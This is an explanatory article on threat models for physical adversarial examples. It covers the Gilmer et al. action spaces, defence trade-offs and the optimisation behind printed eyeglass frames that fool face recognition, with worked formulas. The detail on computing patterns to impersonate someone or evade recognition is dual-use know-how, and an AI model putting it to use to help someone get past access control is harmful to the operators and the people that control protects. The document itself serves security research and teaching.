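# Threat models for physical adversarial examples: fixing the attacker, the constraints and the observer

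## What an adversarial example is and what the definition leaves open

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err, such as a photograph that an image classifier mislabels or a malicious program that a malware detector lets through. People were writing email to get past spam filters long before the term existed. The subject grew quickly after 2013, when researchers found that neural networks that rivalled people on some image-recognition benchmarks failed on pictures that looked ordinary. Whether such a failure matters for security depends on the threat model, a written statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, what limits apply to the input, and who observes it.

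Lujo Bauer, a computer-security researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, began the 2019 lecture *Adversarial Machine Learning* with three photographs. The image-recognition network CNN-F labelled them a lion (with probability 0.99), a race car (0.74) and a traffic light (0.99). Bauer then showed altered copies that looked much the same, which the network mislabelled as a pelican (0.85), a speedboat (0.92) and jeans (0.89). Bauer subtracted each original from its altered copy and amplified the difference threefold for the slide. The next slide repeated the pictures under the heading "Is This an Attack?"

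### How the trick works

A classifier takes in an image as a list of pixel intensities, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes how the network turns this list into a second one, with one number for each class. These numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so people treat them as probabilities. The label is the class with the largest number. If "pelican" scores 0.85, all the other classes, including "lion", share the remaining 0.15.

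Bauer made the altered photographs with a method from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples". The attacker takes an image x, picks a wrong label l, and looks for the smallest change r that produces it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here f(x + r) is the label that the network gives the changed image, and ‖r‖₂ is the size of the change. An exact solution is hard to compute, so Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised a loss that is small when the network gives l a high probability, plus c times the size of r. A larger constant c penalises large changes more heavily. The attacker repeats the search with different values of c and keeps the smallest change that yields the wrong label l.

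OpenAI's blog post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains a single step of such a search. The attacker computes the gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes as each pixel changes. The attacker uses it to find which direction of change raises the probability of, say, "cat", and changes the image slightly in that direction.

Szegedy and colleagues used this method to make the network AlexNet label several unrelated photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, on a scale where 1 is the full range of a pixel. Random noise is much less effective. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, designed perturbations with a distortion of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1, over fifteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable to people, but the classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly.

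### A narrow definition and a broad one

Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" for images with an imperceptible change, and many later authors kept that meaning. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines an adversarial example as an input that a model misclassifies even though it is perceptually indistinguishable from a clean example the model classifies correctly. Carlini and Wagner instead require the new input to be close to the original under some distance measure. These conditions are not equivalent, since the first depends on human perception and the second on a calculated distance, but both require an original for comparison.

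The broad definition does not require an original input that the attacker then alters. OpenAI defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt this definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* because they think what matters about such an input is that an adversary supplied it.

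Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, now also prefers the broad version, though he concedes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) that the field has no agreed definition. He photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a state-of-the-art model gave the picture a single tag, "material". He counts this as an adversarial example, even though nobody had altered a pixel, because he had looked for a strange setting that would fool the model. He adds that an adversarial example may fail to fool the model. If only successes qualified, a model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could use it to compare two defences. He also defines a mistake by the correct answer rather than by what people perceive, since people fall for optical illusions as well.

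Whether hidden voice commands count as adversarial examples depends on the definition. These are sounds that a phone's speech recognition takes for an instruction but people hear as unintelligible noise. A video carrying one might make a nearby phone open a malicious web page. Hidden voice commands clearly qualify under the broad definition. But Carlini and Wagner, who both worked on the attack, say in a footnote that the commands are strictly speaking not adversarial examples, because they do not resemble the original input.

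The broad definition fits security better, because the owner of the phone has no reason to care whether the noise resembled some earlier recording. But it does not specify what the attacker can do, which mistakes are worth causing, or whether anybody is listening. The narrow definition specifies part of this, since the attacker starts from a given input and may change it only slightly. Anyone who drops that assumption has to replace it, and Goodfellow advises defining a game that specifies the moves open to the attacker and defender and how bad each outcome is for each of them.

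### Goals, knowledge and the size of a change

A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. In Goodfellow's example, someone who wants to get past a face-recognition system into a secure building needs the system to identify them as a person with access, because being mistaken for a random stranger wouldn't get them in.

A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can at most send the model inputs and see its outputs. Goodfellow complains that authors use "black box" inconsistently. The attacker may or may not know the training algorithm, may or may not be able to send queries, and may see the full list of probabilities or only the top label. Probabilities are more useful to the attacker because a tiny change to the image shifts an output like "99.9% airplane,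 0.1% cat", which reveals which changes help, but usually leaves the label "airplane" unchanged.

OpenAI points out that hiding the probabilities gives little protection, because the attacker can train a substitute model, attack that one, and try the results on the real target. This works when adversarial examples transfer between models. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) notes that classifiers with different architectures or training data often misclassify the same example. But in the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, examples built against one model produced error rates on the others ranging from 2% to 87.1%, depending on the pair.

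The usual measure of a perturbation's size is an Lp norm. For a list of pixel changes v₁, v₂, … vₙ, the formula is

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Three members of the family are the most common in the literature. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel, and L0 is the number of pixels that changed. For example, a grey image has three pixels with intensities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7. One attacker changes them to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, and another changes them to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9.

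| | Changes 0, +0.3, −0.4 | Changes +0.2, +0.2, +0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | 2 | 3 |
| L2 | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | √(0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04) ≈ 0.35 |
| L-infinity | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. Changing a few pixels a lot can be a smaller perturbation than changing every pixel slightly under L0, but a larger one under L2 and L∞. None of these norms matches human perception perfectly, and Carlini and Wagner do not say which is best.

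Most research on defences uses a norm in the same way. Gilmer and colleagues pieced together the rules of the game from well over fifty papers, many of which never stated them, and named the result the standard rules. The attacker receives a starting point at random from the data, adds a perturbation δ whose Lp norm stays below a fixed limit ε, and wins if the model errs. In practice many papers have the attacker search for

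the δ that maximises L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ < ε,

where y is the correct label and L is a loss that grows as the model does worse on y. This turns the 2013 search round. Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong label and shrank the change, while the standard rules fix the permitted size and let the attacker do as much damage as possible within it. The model's score is then the share of images on which it errs, or the share it still gets right.

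The limit ε lets a researcher score a model on attacked images without asking people to label each one, which is slow and expensive. If an attacked image stays near one with a known label, the researcher can reuse that label. Goodfellow therefore wants ε to be as large as possible without changing what the picture shows, and he calls it a common misconception that the point is to keep the change imperceptible. He regards this setup as a toy game for basic research, and Gilmer and colleagues argue that it corresponds to no specific security concern.

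### Editing a file and changing an object

The standard rules let the attacker set the pixel values of the model's input directly. This is realistic when the attacker uploads a file. An attacker facing a camera controls only what is in front of it, and the resulting image also depends on the camera, the light, the angle and the distance. An attack that reaches the model only through its sensor is a physical attack.

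Kurakin and colleagues tested how much of a digital perturbation survives printing and photographing. They printed clean and altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone under normal indoor lighting, cropped the pictures automatically and gave them to the Inception v3 classifier. Every pixel could change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. A method that takes one step along the gradient cut accuracy to 36.3% on the digital files and 36.4% on the photographs, compared with 79.8% on photographs of clean images. A finer method, which takes many small steps toward the least likely label, cut accuracy to 1.0% on the files but only to 60.0% on the photographs, compared with 71.1% on photographs of clean images. Each condition used only about a hundred images, but there was a large reversal, with the finer method far stronger on files and weaker on photographs.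 Kurakin and colleagues suggest that printing and photographing destroy the subtler perturbations first.

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif et al., 2016) reports the same obstacle with face recognition. A simulated attacker who could alter any pixel of a face fooled the recognition network in every attempt, with an average change of 1.7 per pixel. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, enough to obscure such a small change. Sharif and colleagues therefore confined the perturbation to a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image. They printed the pattern on glossy paper for about 22 cents and attached it to real frames. Unlike Kurakin and colleagues, who changed every pixel slightly, they changed a small part of the image by a large amount.

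Three of the researchers wore the frames in front of a camera, in a white-box attack on networks trained to recognise them. In dodging, the wearer wants the system to mistake them for anyone else. This worked in at least 80% of the images of each wearer, although one of them needed larger frames against one network. In impersonation, the wearer wants to pass for a chosen person. One man passed for the actor John Malkovich in every image, while a colleague passed for Colin Powell in 16% of hers. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) treats dodging as the untargeted attack and impersonation as the targeted one. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) still uses these terms, and notes that attacks with glasses and stickers are sensitive to variation in how the camera captures the image.

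Unlike the lion example, the glasses example involves someone who would want the error and a setting where they would benefit from it. Bauer thinks attacks "may not be meaningful until we fix context", and the lecture uses a few questions to fix it.

- What is the attack scenario? For the glasses it is fooling face recognition, in surveillance or at a controlled entrance.
- What can the attacker manipulate? They can change physical objects in a limited way, but not the position of the camera or the lighting.
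- What may the changed input look like?
- Does the defender, or anyone else who is looking, notice? Bauer wants a study with human participants to measure this. How much it matters varies with the scenario: Sharif and colleagues observe that a person unlocking a phone may have nobody to hide from, while at an airport human operators may be watching the face-recognition system.

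## Writing down the scenario

A researcher can use Bauer's questions as a form to fill in before building an attack or a defence. Gilmer and colleagues supply most of the entries. They want rules of the game under which neither side has a practical method that always wins. They also argue that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should give at least one realistic example where the rules apply.

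### The entries of the form

The first entry in the form is the attacker's goal. It should state both what the attacker gains in the world, such as entry to a building, and the model error that would produce that gain. Gilmer and colleagues assume for simplicity that the attacker succeeds exactly when the model errs. They take it as a sign that the game leaves out something important if the attacker can get the same gain more easily without an error.

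The entry for the attacker's knowledge needs more detail than "white-box" or "black-box". Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a review of attacks on image classifiers, complain that attack and defence papers have long neglected this entry. The review divides the attacker's information into four categories: the model, the data, the training process and any defence. An attacker may have the model's parameters, its exact architecture or only a list of possible architectures, and may be able to query it for scores or only for labels. The form should also give the number of queries.

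How much knowledge to assume the attacker has is a matter of judgement. Gilmer and colleagues repeat older advice from Huang and other security researchers that a designer should expect to keep very little secret, but that assuming an attacker who knows everything can make the analysis too pessimistic. For example, a social media site might ban users the first time they upload a pornographic image, which would leave an attacker with very few queries.

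The next entry is the starting point, if there is one. This is the item that the situation gives the attacker to work with. For example, a spammer who must get one particular message past a filter has a starting point, while a spammer who only wants to get some advertisement through is free to write as many different ones as they like.

A written scenario should describe the attacker's possible actions, meaning what they can change and with what tools. It should also describe the limits on the result, namely what the input must look like or deliver and who might notice the manipulation.

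The order of play matters because whoever moves second can adapt. If the attacker commits to a procedure that does not depend on the defender's model, the resulting inputs have a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect samples and train a new model on them. If the attacker instead designs each input against the finished model, the defender has no fixed distribution to learn. In research on small perturbations, the defender usually moves first, but many papers on detecting adversarial examples left the order unclear, and Carlini and Wagner later broke many of the detectors. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have prevented this. The form should also record whether the game repeats, as it does for spam filters, whose owners can respond to each new trick.

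Gilmer and colleagues often criticize particular attacks based on the money, skill and time they require and the risk of getting caught, although their list of questions does not include these factors.

Suppose a person wants to enter a restricted building whose entrance has a face-recognition camera and a guard. The person wears printed eyeglass frames like those of Sharif and colleagues. The entries below are illustrative, except for details taken from their trials.

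| Entry | One person in printed glasses at a staffed checkpoint |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | Get into the building by having the system take the wearer for one chosen employee (impersonation, a targeted attack) |
| Knowledge | Photographs of the employee and perhaps a similar model to practise on; at the entrance, only whether the gate opens. In the trials the attackers knew the whole model |
| Starting point | The wearer's own face |
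| Possible actions | Print any pattern on the frames and choose a pose; no control over the camera or the lighting |
| Limits and observer | The guard must take the wearer for an ordinary person in glasses |
| Order of play | The operator installs the model, then the attacker designs the frames. The attacker gets one or two tries, and the operator can change the system after a failed one |
| Cost | About 22 cents for the print, a pair of frames, the skill to compute the pattern, and the risk of arrest |

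Filling in the form shows how far the trials are from the scenario. The attacker in the trials has the model's parameters, which a stranger at the gate probably would not have.

A different goal changes several rows at once. Gilmer and colleagues describe a group whose faces are on a list of people banned from an area, and who want to get any one member inside. This attack is untargeted because it succeeds if the system mistakes the intruder for anyone not on the list. The group can also choose which member to send, so the attack has several possible starting points.

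### Five action spaces

An attacker's action space is the set of inputs the attacker may submit. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five.

| Action space | Where the attacker begins | What the input must satisfy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indistinguishable perturbation | An item drawn at random from the data | A person cannot detect any change from the starting point |
| Content-preserving perturbation | An item drawn at random from the data | The content stays the same: a picture of one person must still clearly show that person |
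| Non-suspicious input | Anywhere | A person would take it for a real input |
| Content-constrained input | Anywhere | It carries a payload: it must show a cat, for instance, but any cat will do |
| Unconstrained input | Anywhere | Nothing |

Pay-per-view piracy calls for a content-preserving perturbation. A pirate streams a boxing match to people who have not paid for it, and an automated system compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast. The pirate has to get past the system without spoiling the match. The viewers are on the pirate's side and will tolerate large, obvious changes that pirates already make, such as cropping the picture, adding a large border or filming a television screen. The same action space applies to someone who harasses a person by posting compromising pictures of them. The pictures must still clearly show the victim, but the people who see them are neutral third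 parties.

The main example of a non-suspicious input is an attack on a voice assistant. The attacker hides a command in a voicemail or television advertisement that makes a device in the home unlock a security system or order something. Gilmer and colleagues admit that the example also assumes that somebody is in the room to hear the recording and that the device does not confirm the command aloud. If it does, and the attacker does not mind, the attacker has little reason to make the recording sound innocent, and the input is arguably unconstrained. They also leave open whether a short unintelligible noise would arouse less suspicion than a clean recording that the attacker has altered very slightly.

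Image spam is content-constrained. The spammer composes a picture from scratch and puts the advertisement in it so that text filters will miss the advertisement. The only requirement is that the recipient can read it. Malware is also content-constrained, because the program must still work.

A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face has an unconstrained action space, because the thief can hold up anything in front of the camera and depth sensor. The thief still has to make a physical object, but Gilmer and colleagues treat physical limits separately, and these limits can apply in any of the five action spaces. Similarly, someone wearing the printed glasses needs a non-suspicious input if a guard is at the checkpoint. Removing the guard makes the wearer's action space unconstrained, but the camera and printer still impose the same physical limits.

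In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system where an attacker would need an indistinguishable perturbation, and found no compelling example. They grant that a less noticeable change often helps, since the attacker can deny the attack more easily or use it for longer before someone detects it. But an attacker who cannot make an indistinguishable change may still succeed with a visible one, or with a different starting input. A convincing example would need an observer who has the original, compares it with the new input, and acts even on a difference that looks innocent.

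Fenaux and Kerschbaum took up the five action spaces again in 2024. They judge that the complaint about abstract scenarios with no specific security issue behind them "still partially holds". To put all five into one framework, they borrow the distinguisher from cryptography: a person or automated check D that tries to output 1 for adversarial inputs and 0 for ordinary ones. Adversarial inputs are indistinguishable in their sense when

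|Pr[D(x) = 1 for adversarial x] − Pr[D(x) = 1 for ordinary x]| = 0.

If guards stop 3% of people in printed frames and 3% of people in ordinary glasses, the difference is zero. This definition compares two groups of inputs rather than an input with its own starting point, so it is closer to what Gilmer and colleagues call non-suspicious. Fenaux and Kerschbaum do not name a product or service that would require the stricter condition, and their formal treatment does not overturn the 2018 finding.

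### Looking for an easier route

Papers on defences often begin with an attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash and puts carefully computed stickers on a stop sign so that the cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues respond with a photograph of a knocked-over stop sign. Knocking over a sign takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. An attacker could also put a bag over the sign or cover it with a picture of another one. Stickers take more effort and expertise, and a pattern that works on one model may not work on the model in the car.

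The comparison also suggests a different defence: designing the car to cope with missing signs. A self-driving car has to do this even if nobody is attacking it, because signs blow over in the wind and some intersections lack a sign they should have. A classifier that resists tiny perturbations but misses more ordinary signs would not obviously make the car safer.

The result of this test depends on the attacker's goal, though. Any driver can see a fallen sign and report it, while stickers might stay up for weeks and affect only automated cars. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety sometimes strengthens an attack. An attacker who wants a lasting or deniable effect may have a reason to use stickers, but the entry for the goal must then include that effect.

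Two other published examples do badly on this test. Papernot and colleagues suggested that an attacker could alter a cheque so that a neural network reads a larger amount. Forgers already commit cheque fraud without fooling any network, and a bank will reverse the payment sooner if a teller sees that the picture of the cheque does not match the transaction. Mikhailov and Trusov proposed a number plate that traffic cameras misread. This comes closer than most examples to needing a subtle change, because the police may stop the driver for some other reason and look at the plate. But people may also review the camera's pictures, and a driver could defeat both the camera and the reviewer with a spray that makes the plate overexpose, a retractable cover or fake mud. Gilmer and colleagues expect an attacker at a staffed entrance to prefer a high-quality prosthetic disguise to the printed glasses,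 because the disguise would fool the guard as well as the camera.

### The test-set attack

In the test-set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified inputs and waits for the model to get one wrong. The name comes from the test set, the examples a researcher holds back from training to measure a model's error rate. Gilmer and colleagues use the attack to check whether a set of rules makes sense. Every defence they surveyed had some error on its test set, so every one was open to this attack unless the rules forbade it.

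If a model errs on a share e of ordinary inputs, and the attacker draws n of them independently, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If a model's error rate is 28%, the attacker succeeds on the first try 28% of the time, within five tries 81% of the time and within ten tries 96% of the time. Many of the defences in the survey raised the error rate on unaltered images, which made the defended models more vulnerable to the test-set attack than a model with no defence.

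People attack models this way for fun. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for pictures misclassified by Not Hotdog, a phone app that classifies pictures by whether they show a hot dog. They found ordinary objects, such as a granola bar and a traffic cone, and staged jokes, such as a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The people who posted them presumably had no expertise in machine learning and no access to the model.

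A very low error rate does not always help against a stronger attacker. In an earlier experiment on an artificial dataset, Gilmer and other colleagues showed that an attacker who searched for errors could find them reliably even when the model erred on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs. The test-set attack would almost never work against such a model. At a staffed checkpoint, that attack amounts to walking up with no disguise and hoping for a mistake. Resisting it is a minimum standard, and how much it matters depends on the number of tries in the order-of-play entry. One person might get a single try, but the banned group in the earlier example could send its members one after another.

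### How often an attacker must be present

A defence that raises the clean error, the error rate on unaltered inputs, may still be worth having if attacks are common enough. Let p be the share of inputs that come from an attacker. Then

expected error = (1 − p) × clean error + p × error under attack.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a plot of this trade-off from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). The defence in that paper, ALP, trains a network on attacked images and penalises it for giving an image and its attacked copy different scores. The plot is for an attacker who changes each pixel by no more than a fixed amount and searches for the change in ten steps. According to the plot, a user should prefer ALP to an undefended network only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time and attack in this way.

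The break-even share follows from the formula. If the defence adds Δc to the clean error and takes Δa off the error under attack, the two networks have the same expected error when

p = Δc / (Δc + Δa).

Kannan and colleagues tested ALP on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Under white-box attack, the defended network labelled 27.9% of the images correctly, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network with regular training, so Δa is 27.2 percentage points. The defended network labelled 72% of clean images correctly. If the plot uses these figures, its break-even share of 7.1% implies that Δc is about 2.1 points and that the undefended network's error on clean images is about 25.9%. The table gives the expected error on those assumptions.

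| Share of inputs from an attacker | Undefended network | ALP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 25.9% | 28.0% |
| 1% | 26.7% | 28.4% |
| 7.1% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 40.6% | 36.8% |

The plot includes a third network, which Kannan and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images without ALP's extra penalty. It has a lower clean error than ALP and does better under attack than the undefended network, but it is not the best choice at any value of p. Compared with the undefended network, it raises accuracy under attack only from 0.7% to 3.9%, which is too little to make up for its lower accuracy on clean images.

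The 7.1% figure depends heavily on how good the attack is. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018), published in the same month as Gilmer and colleagues' figure, reported a much stronger attack. Kannan and colleagues had used at most ten steps. Engstrom and colleagues used up to 1,000, with the same limit on each pixel, and ALP's accuracy fell to 0.6%. The attack needed more steps against the defended network than against an undefended one, but it reduced the accuracy of both to roughly 0%. ALP's advantage on attacked images could therefore be at most 0.6 points. With that advantage and the same 2.1-point loss of accuracy on clean images, the break-even share would rise from 7.1% to about 78%. This figure is rough because Engstrom and colleagues attacked a network with a different architecture. They also tested the models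 that Kannan and colleagues had released, and Kannan and colleagues replied that their published results came from other, unreleased models.

The formula also gives every error the same weight. Suppose a face-recognition system had the accuracy figures of the ALP experiment and checked 10,000 people a day, one of them an attacker. The defence would cause about 208 more mistakes a day with ordinary visitors and reduce the attacker's chance of success by 27 percentage points. The operator should use it only if an intrusion is more than about 760 times as bad as one mistake with a visitor. Gilmer and colleagues point out that spam filter designers already weigh errors this way, since losing an important email is worse than letting spam through.

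### The case for working without a scenario

Goodfellow co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues but disagrees with part of it in a separate subsection. The main text argues that a model that errs in a larger volume of the input space should only be easier to attack. Goodfellow answers that this volume is usually irrelevant. The attack that takes one step along the gradient produces a single point for each image, and together these points have zero volume. Yet most undefended models err on them with very high probability, and an attacker can easily exploit such predictable errors. For security, he would rather know whether errors are easy to find, shared by many models and repeatable.

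This is a good objection to the argument from volume. But it does not remove the need for a scenario, because Goodfellow also wants researchers to approximate the conditions in which a model will be used. He thinks it is usually too optimistic to assume that no attacker is ever present, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. He uses the plot with the 7.1% figure as an example of how to choose between these extremes.

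Another defence of work without a scenario is that it makes progress measurable. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy hoped in 2014 that a solution to the toy problem of the norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of a starting point, would carry over to harder problems. Kannan and colleagues chose the norm limit because it suits benchmarks, and they expect realistic attackers to use methods that norms describe badly. They also want robust models for reasons that do not involve an attacker, such as guarantees for a model whose data changes after training. Gilmer and colleagues accept reasons of this kind and direct their criticism at papers that claim to improve security.

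So far, solutions have mostly not carried over as hoped. A defence by Madry and colleagues for handwritten digits had withstood many attacks under the rule that no pixel may change by more than 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues attacked it under a different rule, which required only that the digit stay readable. When they altered the background pixels freely and left the digit alone, the defended model got every image wrong. They also drew a line at a random angle across each image, without using any knowledge of the model, and needed a median of six queries to find an error.

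Worst-case testing is a better argument for the toy problem. An attacker with more options can always imitate one with fewer, so a model that fails against small changes also fails against anyone who can make those changes and others. But a model that withstands small changes may still fail against the stronger attacker, as the digit experiment shows. Inferring failure also requires that the realistic attacker has all the options of the toy one. Someone wearing printed glasses doesn't, because they can't adjust every pixel of the camera's image by a tiny amount, though they can change the colours around their eyes a great deal.

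Worst-case results are also hard to obtain, even in the toy game. Finding the worst perturbation within a norm limit is computationally intractable in general, so researchers report the worst one they found. If their search was weak, the defence looks more robust than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that turned out to be less robust than their inventors had reported. They recommend checking for hardness inversion, where a model appears to do better against a stronger attacker (such as a white-box one) than against a weaker one (such as a black-box one). If this happens, the evaluation must be incomplete.

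A norm-bounded test is a reasonable way to compare models or expose a weak defence. A security claim also needs a written scenario, because the test doesn't show whether a real attacker would face the same limits.

### How current work states its threat models

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a reference taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, the attacker's goals, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge. The last three match the goal, possible actions and knowledge on the form. The taxonomy has no separate categories for the form's starting point, order of play and cost. Its introduction mentions stop signs that a system took for speed limit signs, and people in glasses whom a system misidentified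 "in high-security settings". Sharif and colleagues did not test their glasses in a high-security setting, which was only a possible use of the attack.

Surveys of embodied AI, meaning robots, vehicles and other systems that sense or act in the physical world, use fewer categories. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 500 papers. Its table of adversarial attacks on visual perception has 29 entries, 14 of them physical. The table records whether each attack is white-box or black-box, whether it is digital or physical, the kind of model it targets and the data used. It has no column for the attacker's gain, the starting point, the cost or an observer, so readers cannot use it to find attacks suited to a staffed checkpoint. Li and colleagues count face-recognition access control among the simplest embodied systems, where an attacker can target only what the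 sensor perceives. That is true of the camera and the model, but at a checkpoint with a guard the attacker also has a person to deceive.

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as maintaining task performance under disturbances and changes. The definition does not mention an attacker, so a robot could meet it in ordinary use, where p is zero or close to it, and still be easy for an attacker to fool.

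*REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) states a threat model for its platform, which tests models on questions about images of driving, grasping and other physical tasks. Lou, Zheng and Zhao complain that earlier work was hard to compare because papers assumed different threat models. In their benchmark, the attacker cannot see the model's parameters, gradients, scores or internal states. The attacker uses other models to prepare each input in advance and gets one attempt. This specifies what the attacker knows and the order of moves, but not what the attacker would gain, what the attack would cost or who might notice it.

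Those gaps affect how to read the results. The most successful of the 12 methods, which succeeds 64.8% of the time on average across 13 models, adds instructions to the text of the question. Someone who can only put objects in front of a camera could not do this. Another method changes only parts of the image where a physical alteration would be plausible, and it succeeds 33.0% of the time. But the models answer only 67.1% of the unaltered cases correctly. If the success rate counts every wrong answer, as Lou and colleagues' definition suggests, it would be 32.9% without any changes to the images.

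## What the attacker can change in the physical world

In the form for the staffed checkpoint, the wearer can print any pattern on the frames and choose a pose, but can't control the camera or the lighting. To compute a pattern, someone has to express the wearer's choices as numbers that the computer may adjust, and the camera and lighting as a range of conditions in which the same pattern has to work.

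### The 2016 eyeglass objective

Sharif and colleagues started from the method of Szegedy and colleagues, which looks for a change r that makes the network give a picture x a chosen label. For impersonation, they arrived at this problem:

minimise over r: Σ loss(f(x + r), t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r), where the sum runs over every photograph x in a set X.

X is a set of photographs of the wearer, and t is the person the wearer wants to pass for. The loss is small when the network gives t a high probability. TV, the total variation, is large when neighbouring pixels of the pattern differ sharply. NPS, the non-printability score, is large when the pattern contains colours the printer cannot make. Sharif and colleagues set κ₁ and κ₂, the weights of these two penalties, to 0.15 and 0.25. These values worked, but each attack took too much computation for them to try many others. For dodging,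 they replaced t with the wearer's own identity and reversed the sign of the loss, so that the search makes the correct answer unlikely.

Unlike the 2013 method, this objective has no term for the size of the change. A mask limits where the change can be instead. The notation x + r hides this, and Sharif and colleagues admit in a footnote to their 2019 paper that it is loose: in practice they replace the pixels under the frames with the pattern and leave all other pixels alone. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, a paper about infrared cameras, write the same operation out in full:

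x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · r.

M is a grid with a 1 for every pixel the attacker can change and a 0 for every other pixel. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the formula returns the attacker's pattern where M is 1 and the original picture where M is 0.

The frames cover about 6.5% of an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or roughly 3,260 pixels. With three colour values for each pixel, the attacker can set about 9,800 of the image's roughly 150,500 values. In simulation, dodging still worked in every attempt against all three networks that Sharif and colleagues tested. Impersonation worked in every attempt against two of them and in about 92% of attempts against the third, which could recognise 2,622 people.

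A bigger mask gives the attacker more area to alter but makes the glasses look odder. Only one wearer needed larger frames to avoid being recognized by a network, and his covered 10% of the image. Sharif and colleagues suspect he needed them because he was the only person who wore glasses in that network's training photographs, so the network tended to classify anyone in glasses as him.

The attacker needs to make large changes inside the mask. In 2019, Sharif and colleagues simulated an attacker who could change each colour value of a plain pair of frames by at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Depending on the network, dodging worked between 37% and 85% of the time and impersonation between 3% and 13%. The researchers had to raise the limit to 0.47 to get results close to those of an attacker with no limit.

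The sum over X accounts for small changes in pose and expression. A pattern that fools the network on one photograph may fail as soon as the wearer's head moves. Each wearer therefore posed for 30 to 50 photographs without the frames, keeping a neutral expression and moving slightly, and the search looked for one pattern with a low total loss over all of them. At every step, the computer also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, because real glasses move on the face. But the wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, so the sum does not prepare the pattern for a different distance or for daylight.

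### Smoothness and printability, worked through

The formula for total variation compares each pixel of the pattern with the pixel below it and the pixel to its right:

TV(r) = Σ √((rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²), summed over all rows i and columns j.

Sharif and colleagues give two reasons for keeping total variation low. Natural images consist mostly of smooth patches, so a smooth pattern is less likely to look suspicious. A camera is also unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately, so a pattern that depends on them may not work once photographed. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, traces the total variation term to Mahendran and Vedaldi and cites seven later studies that adopted it.

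The non-printability score of one pixel p̂ is a product over the set P of colours that the printer can make:

NPS(p̂) = Π |p̂ − p|, multiplied over every p in P.

If p̂ exactly matches a printable colour, one factor is zero, so the score is zero. The score of a whole pattern is the sum over its pixels. To find P, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of all colours at even spacing and photographed it. They obtained more than 10,000 printable colours, which they reduced to 30 representative ones to save computation.

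In a simplified example, a patch has two by two grey pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the printer can make only the greys 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. (A real pixel has three colour values, but the arithmetic works the same way.) If the patch is a black-and-white checkerboard, the top left pixel is 0 and its neighbours to the right and below are both 1, so it contributes √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41 to the total variation. The top right pixel has a neighbour only below it, the bottom left pixel has one only to its right, and each contributes 1. The bottom right pixel has neither, so the total variation is 3.41. Each pixel, black or white, has a non-printability score of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the patch's score is 0.32.

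| Patch (top row / bottom row) | TV | NPS | 0.15 × TV + 0.25 × NPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grey stripes: 0.2, 0.5 / 0.2, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Grey checkerboard: 0.2, 0.5 / 0.5, 0.2 | 1.02 | 0 | 0.15 |
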